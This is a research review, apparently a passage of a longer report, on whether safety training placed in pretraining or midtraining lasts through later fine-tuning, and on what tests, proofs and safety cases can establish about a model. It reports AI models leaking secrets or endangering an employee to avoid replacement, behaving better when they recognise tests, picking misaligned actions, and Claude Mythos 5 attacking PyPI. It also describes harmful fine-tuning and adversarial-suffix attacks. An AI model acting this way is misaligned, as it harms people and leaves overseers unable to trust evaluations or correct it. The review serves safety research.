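The advantage shrank and then disappeared as Shang and colleagues replaced more of the maths examples with harmful ones. They tested the models on a different set of requests. With no harmful examples, SafeLM's student complied with 21.4% of these requests and the model with ordinary post-training complied with 38.4%. When 10% of the examples were harmful, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upward there was no real difference. SafeLM itself did better, complying with 23.2% of requests when 20% of the examples were harmful and 40.8% when 40% were.

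### How much of SafeLM's robustness is weakness?

SafeLM scores only slightly better than guessing on two tests of general ability. It scores 26.6% on MMLU, a broad exam with four answer choices per question, where guessing would score 25%. On CommonsenseQA, which has five choices, it scores 21.1%, and guessing would score 20%. SmolLM2 with safety post-training scores 49.6% on MMLU and 45.8% on CommonsenseQA.

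A weak model can look safe because it is bad at being harmful. If somebody asks it for malware and it replies with nonsense, a grader may well mark the reply as harmless. To correct for this, researchers could also give each model harmless requests of similar difficulty. Suppose, to invent some figures, that SmolLM2 could handle 60% of these and SafeLM only 10%. Dividing each model's attack success rate after maths training by its rate of competent answers gives

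14.16 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 24% for SmolLM2,

0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8% for SafeLM.

SafeLM would still be safer, but by three times instead of 18. Shang and colleagues did not make this correction, and the real figures could be better or worse for SafeLM.

SafeLM's weakness probably doesn't fully explain its advantage, because the student distilled from it is as capable as the model with ordinary post-training and still kept more of its safety. After the maths training, SafeLM and the model with ordinary post-training were 13.4 points apart, and the student closed 9.0 points of that gap, or about two thirds. The remaining third could be due to SafeLM's weakness or to safety that distillation failed to pass on.

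Maini and colleagues' original experiment also counts against weakness as the main cause. They trained their own ordinary model for comparison and report that SafeLM did about as well on general tests but was far safer after the maths training. Hugging Face trained SmolLM2 separately, so the large gap in ability that Shang and colleagues measured between it and SafeLM may have little to do with SafeLM's safety data. But if Maini and colleagues' two models were about equally capable, both were probably weak. Their experiment is good evidence that safety added early lasts better in weak models, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of capable ones.

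Differences in grading may also explain why SafeLM looks robust in one study and fragile in another. Li and colleagues counted replies that tended to comply with a harmful request, so even a clumsy answer could count. Their figure of more than 75% at least shows that SafeLM can be trained to attempt to fulfill harmful requests.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with models that differ only in their safety training. One team would pretrain them all with the same network design and amount of text, and check that they were about equally capable before going further. The models would also need to score well above chance on general exams.

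SafeLM differs from the ordinary models it is compared with in the amount of safety material it received, as well as the timing. It was trained on a vast amount before post-training began, while the ordinary models had only a conventional set of safety examples. A fair test would therefore include a model that received all of SafeLM's safety material after ordinary pretraining. If that model kept its safety just as well, the advantage would come from the amount of material, and developers could add that material to models they already have. The test should also include a model distilled from a safe teacher, since distillation has come closest to SafeLM among methods applied after pretraining.

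Every model would then go through several kinds of further training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on harmful examples. The harmless kinds should continue until each model has improved by the same amount at the new task, because a model that learns less may keep its safety only because it has changed less. For the harmful training, attackers should be free to choose the most effective method for each model, including rewriting the weights in an equivalent form, as Rosati and colleagues did. Graders would record separately whether a model complied with a request and whether its answer was useful.

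The team would have to repeat the pretraining several times to see how much the results vary by chance, which would be the main expense. O'Brien and colleagues ran all the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* under a computing contract worth $476,000. A test with four or five versions of a model that size, each trained three times, might cost a few million dollars, which a government institute or a large AI company could easily afford.

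## Whether the stage of training matters

SafeLM's advantage over ordinary models could come from the timing of its safety training, the amount of text or the kind of text. Several teams have since introduced safety material at different stages of training to find out which of these matters.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues suspected that models learn from the internet how an AI is expected to behave, and that stories about murderous computers and essays about AI risk teach them that AIs behave badly. To test this, they pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI.

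One model was pretrained on the ordinary text. For another, a list of banned terms was used to remove most documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining set. Two more were pretrained on the ordinary text plus AI-written news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. In each of these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice, and the text explains why it took one action and rejected the other. The AIs chose well in the documents for one of these two models and badly in the documents for the other.

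The test was the set of 4,174 two-way choices in which, for example, a model designs its own successor. The AI-written documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions. The remaining 1,503 came from a separate source and had no matching documents. Before any post-training, the models picked the misaligned action this often:

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
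| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the last column shows that the model had not just memorised answers. The kind of good example also mattered. Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a kind and steady AI companion. These did much worse than the documents about high-stakes choices, even though they contained more text, possibly because most of a novel is plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs did reduce blackmail, so fiction may work better with other stories or more capable models.

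All the models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt (a standing instruction) describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, while the model trained with good documents did so 9% of the time.

That gap probably overstates the value of starting early. The pretraining documents were aimed at the test, but the post-training data contained little about deception or power-seeking, and the experiment didn't try post-training the ordinary model on conversations about the same scenarios. Tice and colleagues also ran the test on Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, two published models of about the same size that weren't trained on these documents. With the same system prompt, they chose badly 8% and 13% of the time. Olmo 3 had about ten times as much pretraining text, so the comparison is loose, but a model can evidently do well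 on this test without special documents.

The test is also simple, because models of this size cannot manage long tasks with tools. And the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

### The same documents, added late

Tice and colleagues also tried giving the good documents to the model only near the end. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents, without the system prompt after post-training:

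| When the model read the documents | Tokens of documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| During midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| In a short stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

The short final stage delivered most of the benefit of reading the documents throughout:

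(34.9 − 15.2) ÷ (34.9 − 13.2) = 19.7 ÷ 21.7 ≈ 91%.

It did so with one-eleventh as many documents. Because the timing and the number of documents both changed, either could have caused the small remaining gap.

The midtraining result doesn't fit any simple rule. The model read the same amount of text only slightly earlier than in the final stage, but kept about half the benefit. With the system prompt, the difference between the two stages was smaller (13.8% against 9.4%). The team trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

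### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60%

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tests different starting points for SafeLM's safety material, which consists of rewritten harmful text, refusal dialogues and warning markers. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on 600 billion tokens. The safety material was introduced at the start of pretraining for one model, after 20% for another and after 60% for a third. Before that point, the two models with delayed starts were trained only on safe text. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout.

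The best starting point depended on how the finished model generates text. In ordinary use, where a program picks each next token at random from the few most likely, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after post-training. After further training on school maths, the 20% start did best. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, which matches what Maini and colleagues had found.

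SafeLM's search procedure discards continuations likely to lead to a warning marker. With this procedure, the order reversed, and the model that started at 0% was the safest at every stage.

The search needs a good estimate of how likely the marker is, and a model that has predicted markers from the beginning has had more practice at this. Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. The earlier safety training started, the more easily a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether a text was harmful. The paper suggests that a delayed start works better in ordinary use because a model may need a grasp of language and general facts before it can learn safety lessons, but this explanation is a guess.

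Even with the search, starting earlier did not always give better results. Some attackers use an algorithm to find a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes a model comply. The models that started at 20% and 60% resisted these attacks better than the one that started at 0%.

A later start also means less safety material. The model that started at 0% had it mixed into all 600 billion tokens, while the one that started at 60% had it in only the last 240 billion. The earliest start still did not give the best results in ordinary use, which suggests that the order of the text matters as well as the amount of safety material. All three models were trained on safety material until pretraining ended, so the experiment cannot show whether the effects of early exposure last after the exposure stops.

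### Explaining the rules before practising them

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained on the safety text after pretraining but before training on example conversations. The text consisted of AI-written documents about the developer's specification for the model and the reasons behind it.

Suppose a developer has only conversations in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The assistant might like cheap things or American things, or its preference might not extend beyond cheese. Researchers trained one copy of a base model on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by support for America. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy with the affordability documents went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the copy with the America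 documents took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

The team then used the method for safety. In the test, which resembles Anthropic's blackmail scenario, a model can leak secrets or put an employee in danger to avoid being replaced. The specification explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were simple exchanges with no tools. The rates of harmful action were:

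| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

A follow-up experiment used only 41 million tokens of documents and varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents did better at every size, and matched the others with 10 to 60 times fewer conversations. But for Qwen3, enough conversations with written reasoning removed the difference, and both versions came close to zero. In that case the documents reduced the number of conversations late training needed, but late training could reach about the same result without them, though a harder test might still show a difference.

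The content of the documents also mattered. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications around the same five rules and looked for reasoning in which a model twisted a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% when more detailed rules were added, and 2% when the reasons for the rules were explained. The amount of training text was the same in each case.

### The same tokens at different dates

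*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to changing only the stage of training. The researchers wrote a constitution and had a language model use it to comment on about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each comment is a few sentences in the voice of the assistant they wanted to create. The comments added about 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the text.

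One model with 3 billion parameters had the comments in its data throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Another was first trained on the plain documents. In the final stage of pretraining, it was given the documents again with the comments inserted, and was trained only on the comments. Both models were therefore trained on the same tokens and had the same post-training.

The model trained with comments throughout followed the constitution more closely than the model that got them only late in training. It also chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas that its training had never targeted. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the late model favoured learning and creativity. However, the late model did at least as well against trick prompts.

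This is the best evidence so far that some lessons should start early, and it suggests that values and refusals may differ in this respect. Among smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the gap in the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Early training may therefore matter more as models grow, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The finding has limits. The model that started early was trained on comments to the end, so the experiment compared spreading the comments out with bunching them together. Minder and colleagues inferred the models' choices from the probabilities they gave to the options, because models this small often produce noncommittal free-form answers. The advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations were in the same voice as the comments; with ordinary answers, early training made little difference.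 A developer who builds values in early would still have to design the post-training to match.

### When bad text helps

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training text can keep a model from learning it, but Kenneth Li and colleagues argued in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that removing examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour harder to correct. As Tice and colleagues describe the argument, a model trained on toxic text forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training can target.

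Tice and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining chose badly 51% of the time before post-training but only 27% afterwards, which was better than the ordinary model's 35%. Models that read such documents only near the end of pretraining still chose badly about 45% of the time after post-training. The timing may explain the difference, but those models also read far fewer of the documents.

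A related method trains models on documents about bad behaviour. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a word for a special mode and wrote documents in which AIs misbehave in that mode but behave well outside it. After training a 120-billion-parameter model on these documents, they trained it to give reckless medical, financial and sports advice while telling it that it was in the special mode. Without that cue, it misbehaved in unrelated tests 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model not trained on the documents.

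So midtraining can influence what a model takes from later training. But the researchers got about as good results on those tests without any special documents, by telling the model during the reckless training that it was an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice. The documents were also unreliable in a smaller and a larger model of the same family. More text wasn't always better either. In a separate series of runs, the rate of misbehaviour in unrelated tests was lowest, at 19%, with 300 million tokens of documents, and rose to 26% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that, with enough repetition, the model learns the bad behaviour and ignores the condition attached to it.

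There is also evidence that bad text in pretraining can do harm later. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, pretrained a small model on an artificial language of symbols in which every task has one answer labelled aligned and another labelled misaligned. They then trained it to give misaligned answers in one narrow area. On a hard task, the misbehaviour spread further when pretraining had contained more misaligned examples. The symbols carry no meaning, so the result is weak evidence about real insults or deception, but still a reason not to add toxic text without explanation. Rewriting harmful documents, as SafeLM's developers did, may be a safer way to get the same benefit.

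### What later training does to the lessons

Whether these lessons last seems to depend heavily on what later training rewards. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also promoted.

Training on unrelated skills is a harder test. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment that used Tice and colleagues' documents and three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. All three were then trained on reasoning in maths and programming, with no safety training.

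The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the differences between them were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, documents about bad behaviour mostly helped as much as documents about good behaviour. The three copies were about equally safe on average when they worked as agents. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped mainly by drawing the model's attention to alignment. It also notes that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that documents placed earlier in training might have a more lasting effect.

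In a small test, a model that had gone through model spec midtraining kept more of its improvement after further training than one that had not. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) took two of the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues had released and trained them on harmless general examples. The model previously trained only on example conversations lost up to 88% of its improvement, while the one trained on the documents first lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

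Minder and colleagues gave their models further training on chemistry. This weakened the values of all the models, but they remained stronger in those trained on comments throughout pretraining. Refusals weakened more. Compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and introducing the comments early did not clearly protect against this. Mixing 5% safety examples into the chemistry training brought the rate back to about 2% for every model, so it did more to preserve refusals than starting early.

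Training that contradicts the lessons is worse still. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter for choosing crews fairly, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

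The team then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the cheaper crew was chosen over the one the charter required. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still explain the charter and said it preferred following rules to making a profit, so a developer who only talked to the model would not have noticed the change.

Baines and colleagues also found that the model often failed to follow rules it had read about but never practised. It followed such rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. The gain shrank when the team replaced worked examples of those rules in the documents with general descriptions. Part of the benefit of midtraining may therefore come from the worked examples, which a developer could also supply later.

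Character training, which teaches a model a constitution, has the same weakness. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that character training could make a model slower to learn misbehaviour that later reinforcement learning rewarded, but could not stop the model from learning it.

Reinforcement learning can also build good habits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests. The gains carried over to subjects outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure. This is evidence against the claim that late training must be shallow.

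### Separating date, content and amount

None of these experiments independently varies the timing, kind and amount of safety text. A better experiment could use two kinds, such as Tice and colleagues' documents and SafeLM's refusal dialogues, in two amounts, 0.5 billion and 5 billion tokens. It would train separate models with the text in the first tenth of pretraining, spread evenly throughout, or in the last tenth.

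The most useful comparison would be between models given the safety text in the first tenth of training and models given it in the last tenth. The text would be identical and equally concentrated, so only the timing would differ. If the models came out equally safe, developers could wait until late in training to add it. If adding it early helped when the text was documents about AI behaviour but not when it was refusals, that would support Minder and colleagues' finding that values benefit more from an early start.

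Each version would need two kinds of post-training, one ordinary and one with conversations about the same situations as the documents. This would show whether targeted post-training can replace the early text, which Tice and colleagues could not determine. The team would then continue training each model on tasks that agree with the safety text, tasks unrelated to it and tasks that contradict it, and measure how much of the safety training's effect remained.

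Such an experiment is affordable at the size Tice and colleagues used, where one pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on a single H100 chip. The versions with text in the first tenth or throughout need

2 kinds × 2 amounts × 2 dates = 8 full runs,

plus one with no safety text. The versions with text in the last tenth can branch off from that ordinary run. Repeating everything three times makes 27 full runs, or 540,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that is about $1.35 million, plus a small amount for the branches and the later training.

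Models of that size could answer questions about blackmail but could not run a company's email for a week. To learn whether the timing affects what a model does with real tools, a large developer would have to repeat at least the comparison between the first and last tenths of training with a much more capable model.

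## What testing and proof can establish about a trained model

Experiments on safety training measure how often a model misbehaves in tests. An auditor needs to know what they can conclude from those results about the model's behavior in use, and whether a proof could support stronger conclusions.

The charity's assistant resisted 10,000 trick requests. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay with a similar example, lists four claims someone might base on such a record. From weakest to strongest, they are that nobody saw a leak in those tests, that the assistant passed its evaluation, that it will not leak in use, and that it cannot leak. The tests fully support only the first two.

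### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the assistant leaks with probability p each time somebody uses it, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a clean run would be unlikely, so the auditor can rule out any value of p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

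p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service used a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day. The true rate may also be much lower, or even zero.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a clean run is likely to continue. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for some time without failing. That observer should give it an even chance of running for the same time again. Applied to uses instead of hours, their formula puts the chance that 10,000 clean uses will be followed by a million more at

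10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 1,000,000) ≈ 1%.

### When the limit does not hold

The limit of 3 ÷ n applies only if the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose the charity's staff wrote 100 versions of each of 100 trick requests. If all versions of a request succeed or fail together, the staff have effectively run only 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

Conditions can also change after testing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody then knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Even a small change can matter for a language model. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, repeatedly sampled a model's answers to a single prompt. They found no harmful answers at one level of randomness in the model's word choice, and four at a higher level.

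Attackers search for requests that defeat the assistant. If only one wording in ten million does, 10,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, and ordinary users will hardly ever type it. But an attacker who finds it can use it every time and publish it for others.

Tests reveal less about a model that can recognise them. When researchers partly suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, its misalignment rate rose from 0% to about 8%. If a model mistakes 1% of 10,000 tests for real use, only those 100 tests show how it behaves when it detects no test. The upper limit on its failure rate in real use is then again 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million daily uses. In practice, nobody knows what share of tests a model mistakes for real use, so nobody can calculate the limit.

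Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long run without failures. Because a round of post-training can change every weight, the charity would have to start that run again from zero. This is a drawback of making a model safe through a series of late repairs.

### Failures too rare to test for

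Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points out that a problem can be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an extreme case from aviation, a system that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a single failure, or 10,000 copies side by side for about 114 years.

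Testing is more practical for a chatbot, because a test conversation takes seconds and a developer can run thousands at once. Showing that fewer than one conversation in a billion goes wrong would take three billion tests without a failure. If each test cost one cent, the total would be $30 million, which a large AI company could afford. Butler and Finelli allow for such cases. They calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it would take about 16 months. An agent that works on a task for a week is much harder to test in bulk.

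Testing also requires judging all three billion answers. If an automatic grader misses a fifth of the harmful ones at random, the limit rises only from 3 ÷ n to 3.75 ÷ n. But if it always misses a certain kind of harm, no number of tests will reveal that harm.

Evidence about how developers made a system can add to the test results, though less than one might hope. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed on the next one at

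(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Even if all five of the Praxis projects counted as successes, the formula would give only 6 ÷ 7, or about 86%. The formula is also valid only if the next project resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each new model is much more capable than the last. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good development record combined with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

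They prefer not to depend on such reliability. British guidelines for nuclear power told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and to add separate safety mechanisms instead. By the rule above, establishing a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible for anyone if the tests resemble real use.

### What researchers can prove about a neural network

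A proof can cover every input in a range, including those nobody has tried. Proofs about neural networks usually establish local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly.

Suppose a tiny network looks at the brightness of two pixels, a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates

score = max(0, a − b) − 0.1

and reports a stop sign if the score is above zero. In one photo, a is 0.6 and b is 0.25, so the score is 0.25. To prove that the answer holds when each pixel changes by up to 0.05, a tool follows the possible ranges through the network:

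- a lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and b between 0.2 and 0.3.
- a − b therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.45.
- The score lies between 0.15 and 0.35.

The lowest possible score is above zero, so the network outputs "stop sign" for all of the infinitely many photos in that range.

In a larger network, simple ranges soon become too wide to be useful. Many neurons depend on the same pixels and cannot all take their extreme values at once, but the ranges don't account for this. The leading tools track some of these dependencies. If the result is still inconclusive, they split the problem into smaller cases and check each one, but the number of cases can grow enormously.

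Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Tool teams and other researchers proposed these networks, and a network's inclusion does not mean that any tool proved anything about it. The largest is an image classifier that was already in the 2022 competition.

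Language models are transformers, a type of network that is harder to verify. The benchmark devoted to transformers used two image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters. Its designers deliberately kept the networks shallow and narrow, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary photos correctly. The task was to prove that their answers would stay the same if every pixel value changed by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is about 90,000 times as large as these networks and 50 times as large as the biggest network in the competition.

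The tools are improving, partly with the help of AI. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, was written by AI from a person's prompts. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner. Ladner and colleagues also cite a September 2026 proposal for extending such methods to large GPT models, so size may not remain the main obstacle.

Several of the tools that produce these proofs gave wrong answers in the competition, including one wrong answer from the winner. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, which can matter when a score is very close to the threshold. The organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

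### Why "causes no harm" is a different kind of claim

Some networks have a safety rule that a tool can check. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks in the competition, advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible pieces of advice. Engineers can write a rule such as "whenever these five numbers lie in these ranges, do not give this advice", and a tool can check it for every input in those ranges.

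Five numbers cannot describe a conversation, and local robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the output, is a poor test of harmlessness. A model that gives the same dangerous answer to every version of a question is perfectly robust. Small changes to a request can also call for a different answer. A nurse who asks whether a patient can safely take 100 milligrams of a drug needs a different reply from one who asks about 10 milligrams.

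One benchmark in the competition comes closer to chatbot safety. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to recognise, for example, when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, treated each version's 30 numbers as a point, and drew a box around the points. A tool then tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. Such a proof would not cover the language model, and a new rewording may land outside the box. A network like this could still serve as a verified part of a filter for a larger system.

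Nazeri and colleagues explain why a direct proof about a language model's answers is so difficult. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has

100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰

possible answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can check them all. Nobody can list all the harmful ones either. The researchers leave that judgement to a classifier or a human moderator, so even a perfect proof would show only that the judge had no objection.

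A search program can prove that a model is dangerous. It looks for harmful answers to a prompt and adds up the probabilities that the model gives them. If it finds two, with probabilities of 2 and 3 in 100,000, the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt is at least 5 in 100,000, however many other harmful answers exist. This lower limit is certain, provided the judge was right to label both answers harmful. To prove that the probability is no higher than that, somebody would have to show that nearly all the other likely answers are harmless.

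### Putting the evidence into a safety case

No single test or proof covers everything an auditor needs to know, so engineers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a report that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for the setting where it will operate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

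*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how to build a safety case for an AI system. Developers divide the system into smaller parts, such as a model together with the classifier that monitors its output. They argue that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, then look for ways the parts could cause one together. A diagram connects each claim to the claims and evidence that support it.

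For the charity, the top claim might be that the assistant discloses donor records to outsiders in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. If the assistant can read the database and only its training keeps it from disclosing records, the charity needs 30,000 tests without a disclosure. It also has to argue that the tests resemble real questions, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and that attackers will do no better than the testers. The argument about attackers is probably the weakest, and more tests of ordinary questions would not strengthen it.

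If the assistant has no connection to the database, the charity can replace most of this argument with a list of the assistant's connections. The charity still has to consider how the parts interact. For example, a staff member might copy a donor's record from the separate staff tool into the assistant's instructions.

Safety cases for more advanced systems depend on claims that nobody can yet support. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a model that learns honesty through debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. It rests on four claims:

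- The model has become good at debate.
- Being good at debate means that the model is mostly honest.
- The model will not become much less honest in use.
- The people using it can tolerate some errors.

Testers could measure the first of these directly. The second is a scientific claim about what the training produces, and the sketch lists open problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument became compelling.

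Another danger is that a developer who sets out to argue that a system is safe will find an argument even if it isn't, a concern raised in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. In the same discussion, Clymer expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers, which a developer could gain even from a safety case that fails.

### Standards for learned components

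Aviation authorities faced much of this problem when aircraft began to rely on ordinary software. The industry's software standard, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, set no numerical limit on errors because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. Instead, it gave guidelines for good development practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed, but inspectors could at least check whether developers had followed the guidelines.

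The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended the idea to machine learning under the name "learning assurance". In its guidance, EASA asks a developer to define the conditions in which the component will operate, then show that the training data are complete and representative of those conditions. The developer must keep the test data separate from the training data. The developer must also show that the trained model performs well on new data, remains stable under small changes, and still works properly on the aircraft's hardware.

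Some of this evidence can come from proof. For the verification competition, the aerospace company Collins supplied three networks, with up to 262,000 parameters, that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The properties to prove include that the estimate remains stable when sensor readings change by between 5% and 40%, and that it stays within a certain range when the readings stay within theirs.

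The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), has a similar structure, and developers build a safety case as they follow it. They begin with what the wider system needs from the learned component. They turn this into safety requirements, then into requirements for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a pedestrian detector, the data might need to include photos taken at night or in rain and photos of people using wheelchairs. Developers also have to justify their choice of model and training method, verify the result on data not used in development, and check how it works once installed.

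Either standard would be hard for a general-purpose language model to meet. Its developer collected trillions of tokens before anyone had decided what the model would do, and nobody can show that the data represent every possible use. Keeping test data separate is also difficult because the training text comes from across the internet and may include the test questions. Auditors could search Olmo 3's published data for test questions, but most companies keep their pretraining data secret.

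A developer could come closer to meeting the standards by giving a pretrained model one narrow job, such as sorting maintenance reports into ten categories. The developer could define the job, collect representative reports and test the finished component on new ones. This would satisfy much of what the standards require on performance, but it would not explain why the model has thousands of abilities the job does not need, or what might trigger them. An inspector might accept that gap for sorting reports if a mechanic reads each one anyway, but would be very unlikely to accept it for flying the aircraft.

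### Engineering and unsolved science

Austin Long, a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, doubts that these methods can simply be extended to very capable AI. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that anyone who tries will immediately run into the unsolved scientific problems of agent foundations, a field that studies the basic theory of systems that pursue goals.

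Long explains that assurance starts with drawing a boundary around the system, usually with the parts the designer controls inside and the environment outside. The designer will overlook some risks if the boundary is too small, and becomes responsible for risks that nobody can control if it is too large. The designer then states the conditions in which the system is supposed to be safe. Most safety arguments focus on intended use rather than deliberate attacks.

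Claude Mythos 5's attack on the software repository PyPI shows how a capable model can disrupt these steps. The model's own actions took it beyond the conditions its testers had planned for, whereas a brake or a pedestrian detector does not look for ways to reach other systems. To set the limits of those conditions well, the testers would have needed to predict what the model would try in pursuit of its task, and no established theory lets engineers do that.

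Long's argument has less force for simpler systems. The charity needs no theory of goals to draw a boundary around an assistant that has no connection to the database. Proper isolation would have prevented the attack on PyPI, so ordinary engineering can deal with some of the risk while the science is unsettled. Such engineering helps least when the model has to use the internet, write to databases or send messages to do its job.

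### Whether safety pretraining gives better evidence

Building safety in during pretraining does not give an auditor a stronger kind of evidence about a model's behaviour than adding it later. If a model passes all n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, regardless of when it was trained to be safe. A model trained on refusals from the start of pretraining may still recognise a test and behave differently during it.

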